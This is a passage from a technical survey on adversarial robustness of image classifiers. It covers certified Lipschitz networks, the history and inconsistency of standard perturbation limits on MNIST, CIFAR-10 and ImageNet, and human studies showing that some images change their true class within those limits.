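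The same bound can prove that an adversarial example exists. On a step of length $r$ straight against the gradient, $f$ is at most $m - gr + \tfrac{1}{2}Kr^2$. If $g^2 > 2Km$, this goes below zero just beyond

$$r = \frac{g - \sqrt{g^2 - 2Km}}{K}.$$

If $m = 1$, $g = 2$ and $K = 1$, the boundary with this wrong class must be between 0.45 and 0.59 from the image, and a single gradient step will always cross it.

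Entesari and colleagues applied this to a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 56.19% clean accuracy. At an ℓ2 limit of 36/255, they certified 47.16% of the images, and the existence proofs showed that robust accuracy was at most 49.74%. PGD lowered that upper bound to 48.46%, so the true robust accuracy lies within a 1.3-point range. But the network is far less accurate than the leading ones.

Among certificates that hold with certainty, the highest accuracies under the ℓ2 norm now come from networks that bound only the slope. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that a known Lipschitz constant certifies an image with a single run of the network, but ordinary training leaves the constant unknown. The product of the most each layer can stretch its input, which Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet, is a bound on the constant but is usually far too high. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson,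 2026) avoids this by using orthogonal weight matrices, which leave the length of every input unchanged, so the product is exactly 1. Between these layers, the network shifts features to neighbouring positions and takes the absolute value of some of them. The absolute value has a kink, so this network has no finite curvature bound.

The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 limits. SLL and BRONet (2025) are earlier networks with bounded slope. The last two rows show results with extra training images from a generative model.

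| Network | Parameters | Clean images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entesari and colleagues, six layers | 4 million | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
| SLL | 1 million | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| SLL with curvature penalty | 1 million | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
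| BRONet, extra data | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, extra data | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The two small SLL networks provide the fairest test of curvature. Adding the penalty raised certified accuracy at all three limits, by 5.1 points at the largest limit, but lowered clean accuracy by 4.0 points. Entesari and colleagues did not try the penalty on networks as large as BRONet or LipNeXt, so its value at that scale is unknown.

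On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters classified 57.0% of clean images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a perturbation limit of 36/255. A second LipNeXt network, trained for an ℓ2 limit of 1, had a certified accuracy of 22.4%.

These certificates are deterministic, whereas those from randomised smoothing hold only with a chosen probability. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. A probability close to 1 requires many copies. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing alongside Lipschitz networks as the state of the art for ℓ2. Singla and Feizi proved that the noise also bounds the curvature of the smoothed classifier, so smoothing is another way to obtain a finite $K$.

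An ℓ2 certificate gives little protection under the ℓ∞ norm. For a CIFAR-10 image, a certified ℓ2 distance of 108/255 guarantees that the prediction stays the same only for ℓ∞ changes of up to 1.95/255, about a quarter of the usual limit of 8/255.

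## How the usual distance limits were set

Papers commonly use five distance limits. Under ℓ∞ they are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and under ℓ2 they are 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet. Papers seldom give a reason for these numbers, and the reasons they do give support different limits.

### Two early reasons

Goodfellow and colleagues based their limit for ImageNet photographs on the precision of image files, and gave a different reason for handwritten digits. An 8-bit image file discards any difference smaller than one step, so a classifier should not respond to changes that small. They therefore used a limit of one step for their example photograph of a panda. (They wrote it as 0.007 instead of 1/255, which is about 0.004, because GoogLeNet converts pixel values to a different scale.) By this standard, the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is eight times too large.

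"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used a limit of 0.25 for MNIST. Nearly every pixel in these images is either ink or no ink, and the paper gave this as the reason a classifier should cope with changes within a range of width 0.5, which is 0.25 in each direction. People can easily see such changes but can still read the digits. For CIFAR-10, the paper used 0.1 and gave no reason. That limit applied to preprocessed images, so it isn't directly comparable with 8/255.

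Requiring a change to be undetectable is much stricter than requiring the digit to stay readable, and later papers don't always distinguish the two. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), for example, describes the ε in FGSM as small enough to be undetectable, which was true for the panda image but not for the digits.

### 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues used both of these limits in June 2017, though they may not have been the first. The main text of their paper doesn't justify either number. There they write only that the allowed changes should capture perceptual similarity, and that better measures of similarity are an important subject for future work. They do give an upper bound of 0.5, since larger changes can turn any image plain grey.

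The distance limits probably spread more through the published networks of Mądry and colleagues and of TRADES than through any argument. Croce and colleagues note that testing new ℓ∞ attacks on these networks became common practice. Anyone who wanted comparable results had to use the same limits, or nearly the same.

The MNIST limit of 0.3 is also close to the largest at which standard adversarial training worked. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) retrained the network at limits from 0.1 to 1.0 and had no success above 0.3. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) found that the training loss stopped falling when the limit was above about 0.35, and proposed a different weight initialisation for larger limits. The choice of 0.3 may therefore reflect what training could achieve as much as what people can read, although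 neither paper claims this.

### 4/255 for ImageNet, and the ℓ2 limits

Early competitions on ImageNet-like pictures used a range of limits. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes a 2017 contest in which the organisers chose values from 4/255 to 16/255. *CAAD 2018* (2018) reports the same range for a later contest and explains that it was meant to keep the changes imperceptible.

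*Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) trained at limits up to 4/255 and reports that robust training is hard when the limit, ε, is large. Later that year, *When NAS Meets Robustness* adopted its settings, including the 4/255 limit. Croce and colleagues then made 4/255 the limit for their ImageNet leaderboard. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) instead used 8/255 for its main ImageNet experiments and added results at 2/255 and 4/255 to compare with earlier work. Its method had 48.2% accuracy under attack at 2/255 and 36.1% at 4/255.

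The ℓ2 limits are even less well documented. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) lists 3.0 for ImageNet in a table of training settings. For CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein tested five published networks at 0.5 in 2020, but *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had used 1.0. Both the first use of 0.5 and an argument for it are hard to find.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advised researchers to choose any distance limit carefully and justify it. Most later papers have instead cited an earlier paper for theirs.

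### The limits do not agree with one another

Papers give the CIFAR-10 limit as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, but these are not quite the same, because 0.031 is only 7.9/255. If the altered image has to be an ordinary 8-bit file, 0.031 lets each value change by at most seven steps, while 8/255 allows eight. Croce and Hein therefore listed networks with a limit of 0.031 separately. The MNIST limit of 0.3 is 76.5 steps, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 limit.

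The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits are more seriously inconsistent with each other. On CIFAR-10, changing every pixel value by the full ℓ∞ limit produces a change 3.5 times as long as the usual ℓ2 limit allows. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 4/255 produces an ℓ2 length of 6.1, about twice the usual limit of 3.

The table shows, in steps of 1/255, how far each value can move if an attacker spreads the change evenly over the image. The ℓ1 limits are the reference values that Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used for AutoAttack in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

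| Norm | CIFAR-10 limit | Steps per value | ImageNet limit | Steps per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 8 | 4/255 | 4 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| ℓ1 | 12 | 1.0 | 40 | 0.07 |

From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the allowed change per input value halves under ℓ∞, stays almost the same under ℓ2 and falls to about a fifteenth under ℓ1. This comparison is rough, because ℓ2 and ℓ1 also let an attacker concentrate the change on a few values. Even so, the six limits seem unlikely to reflect a single view of what counts as a small change.

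This mismatch affects what researchers conclude about training. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on two networks that Engstrom and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The CIFAR-10 network had 51.0% accuracy at the ℓ∞ limit and 59.3% at the ℓ2 limit. The ImageNet network had 32.2% and 4.3%. At least part of the difference in ℓ2 accuracy could come from the limits, because the ℓ2 limit is 29% of the length of a full ℓ∞ change on CIFAR-10 and 49% on ImageNet. The results therefore don't by themselves show that ℓ∞ training protects against ℓ2 attacks only on small pictures.

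*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) set the limit for each norm by increasing ε until the accuracy of an undefended network fell below 1%. On CIFAR-10 this gave 0.024 (about 6/255) for ℓ∞ and 0.78 for ℓ2. By this rule, the usual ℓ∞ limit is about 30% too high and the usual ℓ2 limit about 35% too low. The rule makes the norms comparable in their effect on one ordinary network, but it would give different numbers for another network or a stronger attack. It also doesn't account for whether a person would still give the picture the same label.

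### ImageNet results at 4/255 and 16/255

The ImageNet experiments of Qin and colleagues show how much a comparison of defences can depend on the distance limit. They compared LLR, which penalises departures from local linearity, with adversarial training and with a network that has added denoising components. They used both the usual attack and one that tries to make the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class.

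| Limit | Training | Clean images | Under attack | Random class reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255 | Denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| 4/255 | LLR | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | Denoising | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| 16/255 | LLR | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

At 4/255, LLR is the best method by more than seven points. At 16/255 it comes last. The gap is narrow under attack, but its accuracy on clean images is 12.9 points below adversarial training and 15.6 points below the denoising network. The networks tested at 16/255 were trained separately for that limit, and the adversarial and denoising networks among them came from another research group.

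All three methods fell below 8% accuracy at 16/255. Qin and colleagues suspected that the test was unfair, though the methods may also have failed. In the attacked images, they saw what appeared to be parts of other objects laid over the original, and they concluded that the changes were no longer imperceptible. They called for a debate about what robustness on ImageNet should mean.

The contest organisers had allowed changes of up to 16/255 because they assumed nobody would notice them. Other published estimates of what people notice also vary. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes a change of 16/255 to a CIFAR-10 image as barely detectable, but people in the trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) spotted changes of 8/255 more than 80% of the time.

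### Accuracy curves and smallest distances

One way to avoid choosing a limit is to report accuracy at every limit. Let $d_i$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify image $i$, with $d_i = 0$ if it is already wrong. For $n$ test images, robust accuracy as a function of ε is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{number of images with } d_i > \varepsilon}{n}.$$

Suppose a network misclassifies one of five unmodified images, and the smallest changes that make it misclassify the other four are 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 14/255. Its robust accuracy is 60% at a limit of 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and zero at 16/255. The full curve of robust accuracy against distance limit can be computed from the smallest distances, which also show which images are fragile. Attacks such as FAB can overestimate these distances but not underestimate them, so a measured curve is an upper bound on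 the true robust accuracy at every limit.

A curve of accuracy against the distance limit can show that the ranking of two networks depends on the limit. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* found a defence that did better than PGD training at ε = 0.05 and worse at 0.15. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 limits, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. Some of this movement may come from the choice of networks, since many had been trained for other norms. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues report only one pair whose curves cross beyond the usual limit.

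A curve doesn't say which network is better when two curves cross. The area under the curve reduces each one to a single number, which equals the average of the smallest distances. In the five-image example it is 6 steps. But very different networks can have the same area:

- Network A withstands changes of up to 10 steps on 60% of images and misclassifies the rest, so its area is 6.
- Network B withstands changes of up to 20 steps on 30% of images and misclassifies the rest, so its area is also 6.

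At 8/255, model A is twice as accurate as model B under attack, but at 16/255 A scores zero and B still scores 30%. A step in ε near 16/255 counts as much towards the area under the accuracy curve as a step near zero, even if most people would call the picture altered at that distance. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* therefore cuts the area off at a maximum ε. It offers two cut-offs, 16/255, because larger changes become visible, and 30/255, because people no longer recognise the class beyond it. The area therefore still depends on the choice of a limit.

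Scionis and colleagues avoid a hand-picked cut-off by comparing networks with one another. They imagine a network that matches, on each image, the largest distance any network in the comparison achieved. A real network's score is its area divided by the imaginary network's area. The score therefore depends on which networks are in the comparison, and it still weights all distances equally.

The choice of norm also remains open. A CIFAR-10 network by Gowal and colleagues ranks first of 20 under ℓ∞ but 16th under ℓ2. Scionis and colleagues say that users should also consider where along the curve robustness matters most for their purpose.

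Measuring the whole curve also has a practical drawback, because all the attacks that Scionis and colleagues combine rely on gradients. They warn that the results are unreliable for networks that mask gradients. At the usual ℓ∞ limits, their largest set of attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on only 13 of 30 networks, compared with 29 under ℓ2.

### The case for a fixed limit

A limit stated in advance makes a claim of robustness testable. If a developer claims that a network resists ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, a single adversarial example within that distance refutes the claim for that image. Carlini and colleagues point out that an example outside the limit, or one measured in another norm, may be useful but does not break the defence. Without a limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog.

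A shared limit also makes results comparable. The leaderboard of Croce and colleagues had more than 120 evaluations when they described it, and readers can compare two entries on the same list without checking how each developer chose ε. Each network is tested at the limit it was trained for. An earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, tested some defences against kinds of change they were not trained for, and with excessively large changes.

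The usual limits can also serve as a minimum test. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness to small ℓp changes doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks, but they think a network that lacks the first will almost certainly lack the second. This is a judgement that has not been proved. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign, for instance, cannot adjust every pixel of the camera image separately, as an ℓp attack can. The argument is also much stronger at small limits such as 4/255 than at 16/255, where a network may fail only because the picture has changed too much.

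A regulator using such a test would have to choose a distance limit, and European law has not set one. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of robustness. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must guard against where appropriate, but it specifies neither a norm nor a distance. Under the same article, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

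## When a fixed distance gives the wrong verdict

Tests of robust accuracy assume that people would give every image within the distance limit the same label as the original. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that turns an image $x$ into a picture of another class. If the limit is above $\varepsilon^*(x)$, some images within it belong to another class, and a network that keeps the original label for every image passes the test while misclassifying them. If the limit is below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a network can pass the test and still fail on slightly larger changes that don't alter the picture's class. A single limit avoids both problems only if the smallest class-changing perturbation is about the same size for all images and in all directions.

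### Digits that change class inside the ball

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and three colleagues tested the assumption on handwritten digits from MNIST. They took a test digit and searched the training set for a similar-looking digit of another class, rotating, shifting, shearing or resizing the training digits if that gave a closer match. They then moved every pixel of the test digit towards the match by at most 0.3, the customary ℓ∞ limit. They also made ℓ0 versions, which altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The search used no information about the networks under test.

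Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. The same five researchers extended the study in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), adding a limit of 0.4 and a set of 50 digits that one of them had altered by hand in an image editor.

| Change | Made by | Digits that people relabelled |
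|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| ℓ0 | Program | 55% |
| ℓ∞, limit 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| ℓ∞, limit 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, limit 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| ℓ∞, limit 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The 55% and 21% figures may be slightly too high. A digit was supposed to count only if at least 70% of people agreed on the new label, and the text of the 2019 paper gives 48 and 14 digits out of 100 by that rule. The higher figures may also include digits where a new label got the most votes but less than 70%.

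A classifier that always agreed with people would change its answer on the relabelled digits, and the standard test would count each change as a failure. Its robust accuracy at a limit of 0.3 could therefore be at most about 79%, or 86% by the stricter count. Mądry and colleagues' network keeps its answer under AutoAttack on 88.50% of digits. Some of that score probably comes from digits on which the network should have changed its answer, although 100 digits are too few to estimate how much.

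On the 21 digits that people relabelled at 0.3, this network never gave the new label, while an ordinary network gave it for seven. The comparison at 0.3 is weak, because the 2019 study used a different ordinary network that also never gave the new label. At 0.4, the ordinary network matched people's labels on 51% of the relabelled digits, and a defence called Binary-ABS matched them on 8%. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against PGD with limits from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger limits matched people's labels less often.

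A certificate doesn't prevent this error. One published network came with a proof that, for at least 87% of MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 could alter its correct answer. On the 100 digits that the program had altered by 0.4, the network gave the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 hand-altered digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label, and for many of these images that label was no longer right.

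A classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white shows how such errors arise. MNIST pixels are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so changing them by less than 0.5 almost never affects the classifier's output. But if the extra strokes that distinguish a 4 from a 1 are dark grey, rounding turns them black and the classifier can't tell the two digits apart.

### Why such networks still do well on test data

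A network can ignore meaningful changes without making more mistakes on ordinary images. Tramèr and colleagues explain why using a small example with two classes, +1 and −1. One input value is half the class label, so it is +0.5 or −0.5, and it alone determines the correct answer. A second value is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the class in general, but in the cleaned-up dataset it matches the class about 95% of the time.

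A classifier that uses only the second value is right on about 95% of the dataset, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first value alters the correct answer and leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. The limit can therefore be set to nearly twice the distance at which the correct answer changes, and measured accuracy won't fall.

In MNIST, where every digit is centred and straightened, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good guide to whether a digit is an 8, though it is probably a poor guide for digits in general. Tramèr and colleagues tried to break such accidental links by rotating and shifting the training images. The resulting networks' labels matched people's more often on the altered digits, but the networks trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

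Wang describes a related trade-off in a network's last layer. A layer that compares an image's features with class averages reacts less to small changes in those features than a layer that uses the usual weighted sums. This protects it from adversarial noise but makes it worse at detecting real differences between classes.

### Classes that lie far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest images from different classes in four datasets. In all four, it was more than twice the distance limit, which seems to contradict the digit experiments.

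| Dataset | Limit used | Twice the limit | Closest training images | Closest test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The last two rows leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes.

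If images from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class containing the nearest image is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of size up to $r$. An image of a cat, for example, is at distance zero from the cats and at least $2r$ from every other class. After a change of size $r$, it is at most $r$ from the cats and still at least $r$ from the other classes, so no other class is closer. Yang and colleagues concluded that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on these datasets, and that the observed trade-off comes from current training methods.

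The MNIST limit of 0.1 in their table is lower than the usual 0.3, but the conclusion also holds at 0.3, because twice that is still less than 0.737. Yet people gave a different label to about a fifth of the digits altered within the 0.3 limit. Both results can be true because the altered digits aren't in the dataset. They contain grey strokes, while MNIST's strokes are nearly white on black. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large dataset, collected in the same way, might contain no such digits.

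The ℓ∞ norm also makes the gap between classes look more meaningful than it is. Two MNIST digits are almost 1 apart if even a single pixel is white in one and black in the other. This is true of two 3s as well as of a 3 and a 5, so a large distance between classes doesn't show that the space between them contains no recognisable digits.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the datasets, not every possible image. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. That supports their claim about test accuracy, but an attacker can construct the rare images.

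The measured gap is therefore a poor basis for choosing a limit. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) uses it to evaluate robustness to image corruptions, which nobody chooses to be as harmful as possible. For adversarial changes on CIFAR-10, half the gap would give a limit of about 27/255. But according to Tramèr and colleagues, Sharif and colleagues found in 2018 that even changes of 25/255 can reliably make people mislabel CIFAR-10 images.

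### Pixel distance and visible change

Sharif and colleagues argued that closeness in pixel values is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Shifting an image by one pixel, for instance, can change it very little to the eye but by a large amount in norm. A change that is small in norm can also alter what people see if it falls in the right place.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the second case with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. A change with an ℓ2 length of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. No ℓ2 limit separates the two changes, so a network that ignores all changes of that length misclassifies the pineapple, and one that doesn't may misclassify the noisy goldfinch. However, 19 is more than six times the usual ImageNet limit of 3, so the example is an objection to the ℓ2 norm, not to that limit.

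In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) gives similar examples from MNIST. Under the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, a digit can be closer to a digit of another class than to a noisy copy of itself. He notes that researchers use norms because they are easy to implement and to study mathematically. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) had called the ℓ∞ norm a reasonable but arbitrary choice, because people notice how many pixels change as well as how much each one changes.

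A better distance might solve the problem, but a perfect one would be very hard to build. Suppose a distance placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone who had it could classify images perfectly with one labelled example per class, by choosing the class of the closest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. An imperfect distance could still be much better than the usual norms.

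In 2020, Laidlaw and colleagues tried a distance that compares the activations two images produce inside a trained network. Differences in these activations match human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. Classifiers trained against changes that were small by this measure also resisted several kinds of attack that were not used in training.

The drawback is that the distance comes from a neural network, which can have adversarial examples of its own. An attacker can search for a change that is small by this distance but obvious to people. The protection also has limits, since one such classifier failed completely under an ℓ1 attack.

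### Changes that influence people

Adversarial changes made to fool networks can also affect people, though the size of the effect depends heavily on the experiment. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) began by briefly showing people altered photographs and asking them to choose between two classes. Changes of up to 32/255 raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the same pattern turned upside down, a control that hardly affects networks.

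In three further experiments, with nearly 400 participants each, people could look for as long as they liked at two altered copies of one photograph. They chose the copy that looked more like, say, a cat. The changes ranged from 2/255 to 16/255. People chose the copy that the networks rated as more cat-like about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and this preference grew with the size of the change.

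This shows that people are sensitive to the patterns that fool networks, but not that they misclassify the pictures. Often neither copy showed a cat, and the participants had to pick one anyway. The finding therefore gives little reason to doubt the original labels at small distances.

Earlier studies disagree about how similarly people and networks interpret adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can often predict which label a machine will give to such an image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features. When its experiments controlled for the choice of images and possible answers, agreement fell almost to chance.

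The effects are much larger when the attacked network is robust. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo altered photographs by attacking either ordinary or adversarially trained networks, with an ℓ2 limit of 30 on each change. People then saw the photographs for a fifth of a second and assigned them to one of nine animal categories.

Image changes made with an ordinary network had almost no effect on how people categorised the images. When the changes were made with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

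An ℓ2 limit of 30 is ten times the usual one for ImageNet. A change of that size, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each value by about 20 steps out of 255. The experiment suggests that a test at a fixed distance becomes less trustworthy as networks improve, because attacks on robust networks produce changes that people find meaningful. It doesn't show that people misread images within the usual limit.

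### A predicted plateau at 90% on CIFAR-10

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues examined whether this already affects the standard CIFAR-10 test at 8/255. To estimate how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy, they first adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to the resulting losses.

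For $N$ parameters and $D$ training images, the formula is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows, but $E$ remains no matter how large both become. $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the synthetic images, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured with FID, a score that is lower when the images more closely resemble real ones. For perfect images, with an FID of zero, they estimated $A = 6.69$, $B = 9.89$ and $E = 0.48$.

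They converted loss to accuracy under a PGD attack with a straight line,

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

A loss of 0.48 gives a predicted plateau of 89.8%. The best image generators used had an FID of about 1.7, which raises $E$ to 0.56 and lowers the plateau to about 84%.

The formula works well within the range they could test. It predicts an accuracy of about 73% for their largest network, which had 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images (some repeated). The measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%, a record at the time. Their settings also used compute more efficiently than earlier work. With the same training budget, a network less than a third the size of the previous record holder was about one percentage point more accurate.

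The plateau is much less certain, because it lies about 16 percentage points above any accuracy in the data. A second formula that fitted about as well gave $E = 0.52$, which corresponds to a plateau of about 87%. The practical conclusion depends less on the exact plateau. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching 90% would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their own record took a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

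### How people did on the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack, to find out why accuracy might level off below 100%. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions and then the clean ones. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions, and each did at least 21% worse.

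If people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%. This is close to the predicted plateau of 89.8%, but the plateau is uncertain enough that the agreement may be partly luck. The figure also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network. An attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further.

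GPT-4 labelled the images as a fourth rater and got 44.12% of the 2,629 right. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same mistake. For example, some attacked images of horses had come to look like dogs.

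Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. This changes the scores as follows:

| | All images | Valid images only |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The usual limit of 8/255 therefore appears too large for at least 7% of CIFAR-10 test images. The exact figure is uncertain because it relies on three raters from Bartoldson and colleagues' own team. The researchers put some of the images online so others could label them too.

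People also checked only the images on which the network had failed, so the proposed correction of removing invalid images could only raise its score. Some of the 7,371 successes may also have nearby images with a different true label, and the network would be wrong to keep its answer on those, as with the altered digits. Attacking another network would produce different images, so the invalid ones might differ too.

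The same problem can affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that ten steps of PGD turned into something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training would still teach the network to label it a horse.

### A 2026 case for blaming the network

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, keep the fixed distance of 8/255 as their test. They write that the changes that fool networks do not fool people, and they blame how networks divide up the space of images. For each class, they studied the set of all images to which a network assigns more than 90% probability of belonging to that class. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until that probability passed 90%.

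To measure how many dimensions such a set fills, they used the participation ratio. If $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, it is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The effective dimension of a set of samples equals 10 if they vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest. For real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, it is about 10. For an ordinary network's set, it is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and nearly all of the samples look like noise to people. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set this large comes close to every image, so an attacker only ever needs to make a small change.

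Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the dimension was lower, but even the most robust networks had a dimension of about 250. Samples became recognisable for only a few of these networks' classes, such as deer, where the set sampled had a dimension of 80.

The explanation has weaker support than the correlation. In the simplified model, raising the dimension to its maximum reduces the average squared distance from a random image to the set from about 500 to about 50, but that is still an ℓ2 distance of about 7, four times the largest ℓ2 change that fits in the 8/255 ball. The comparison with people is also uneven, because it compares every image that a network accepts with photographs that someone took, while people would also recognise cats in drawings, in odd colours or under heavy noise.

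The claim that people aren't fooled conflicts with the findings of Bartoldson and colleagues, whose network is one of the 18. The claim is a good approximation for ordinary networks, where people see the altered images as the same picture. For the most robust networks, people need to check the failures before all of them are counted against the network.

### Attackers who need not stay nearby

Even a perfect measure of visible change would be the wrong test of robustness if real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. Gilmer and colleagues made this argument in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They looked for realistic security problems in which people must be unable to tell the attacker's altered input from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over.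 A spammer can start from any text or picture, as long as the message sells something and gets past the filter.

On this view, a model with high robust accuracy at 8/255 is protected against an attacker that few systems face. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to state a realistic attacker's goals and abilities, then test defences against that attacker.

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando and colleagues argued that language models add a further difficulty. With images, anyone can check an attack by measuring the distance and comparing two labels. An attacker on a language model can usually write any text, so there is no obvious distance limit on the search. Success might mean that the model gives harmful advice, and people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. They warned that another decade of work on such loosely defined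 problems might bring little real progress.

Their argument also gives a reason to keep the older test. Robustness within a small ball is precisely defined, and researchers have still not achieved it after more than a decade, so it remains a useful measure of whether methods work. Jacobsen and colleagues, who demonstrated label changes inside the ball, also call norm-bounded robustness a useful benchmark task, but they object to treating it as robustness to all adversarial examples. They warn that one radius may not suit a whole dataset, because some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. Salvatore and colleagues value the test as practice for the wider problem of making AI systems behave as people intend.

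Marro and Lombardi defend the usual definition as a simplification of human perception that is adequate when ε is small enough. Their defence works for the test itself at a limit of 1/255 or 2/255, where hardly any picture could change its class and a network that changes its answer is plainly wrong. But the human studies suggest that 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST are too large for some images.

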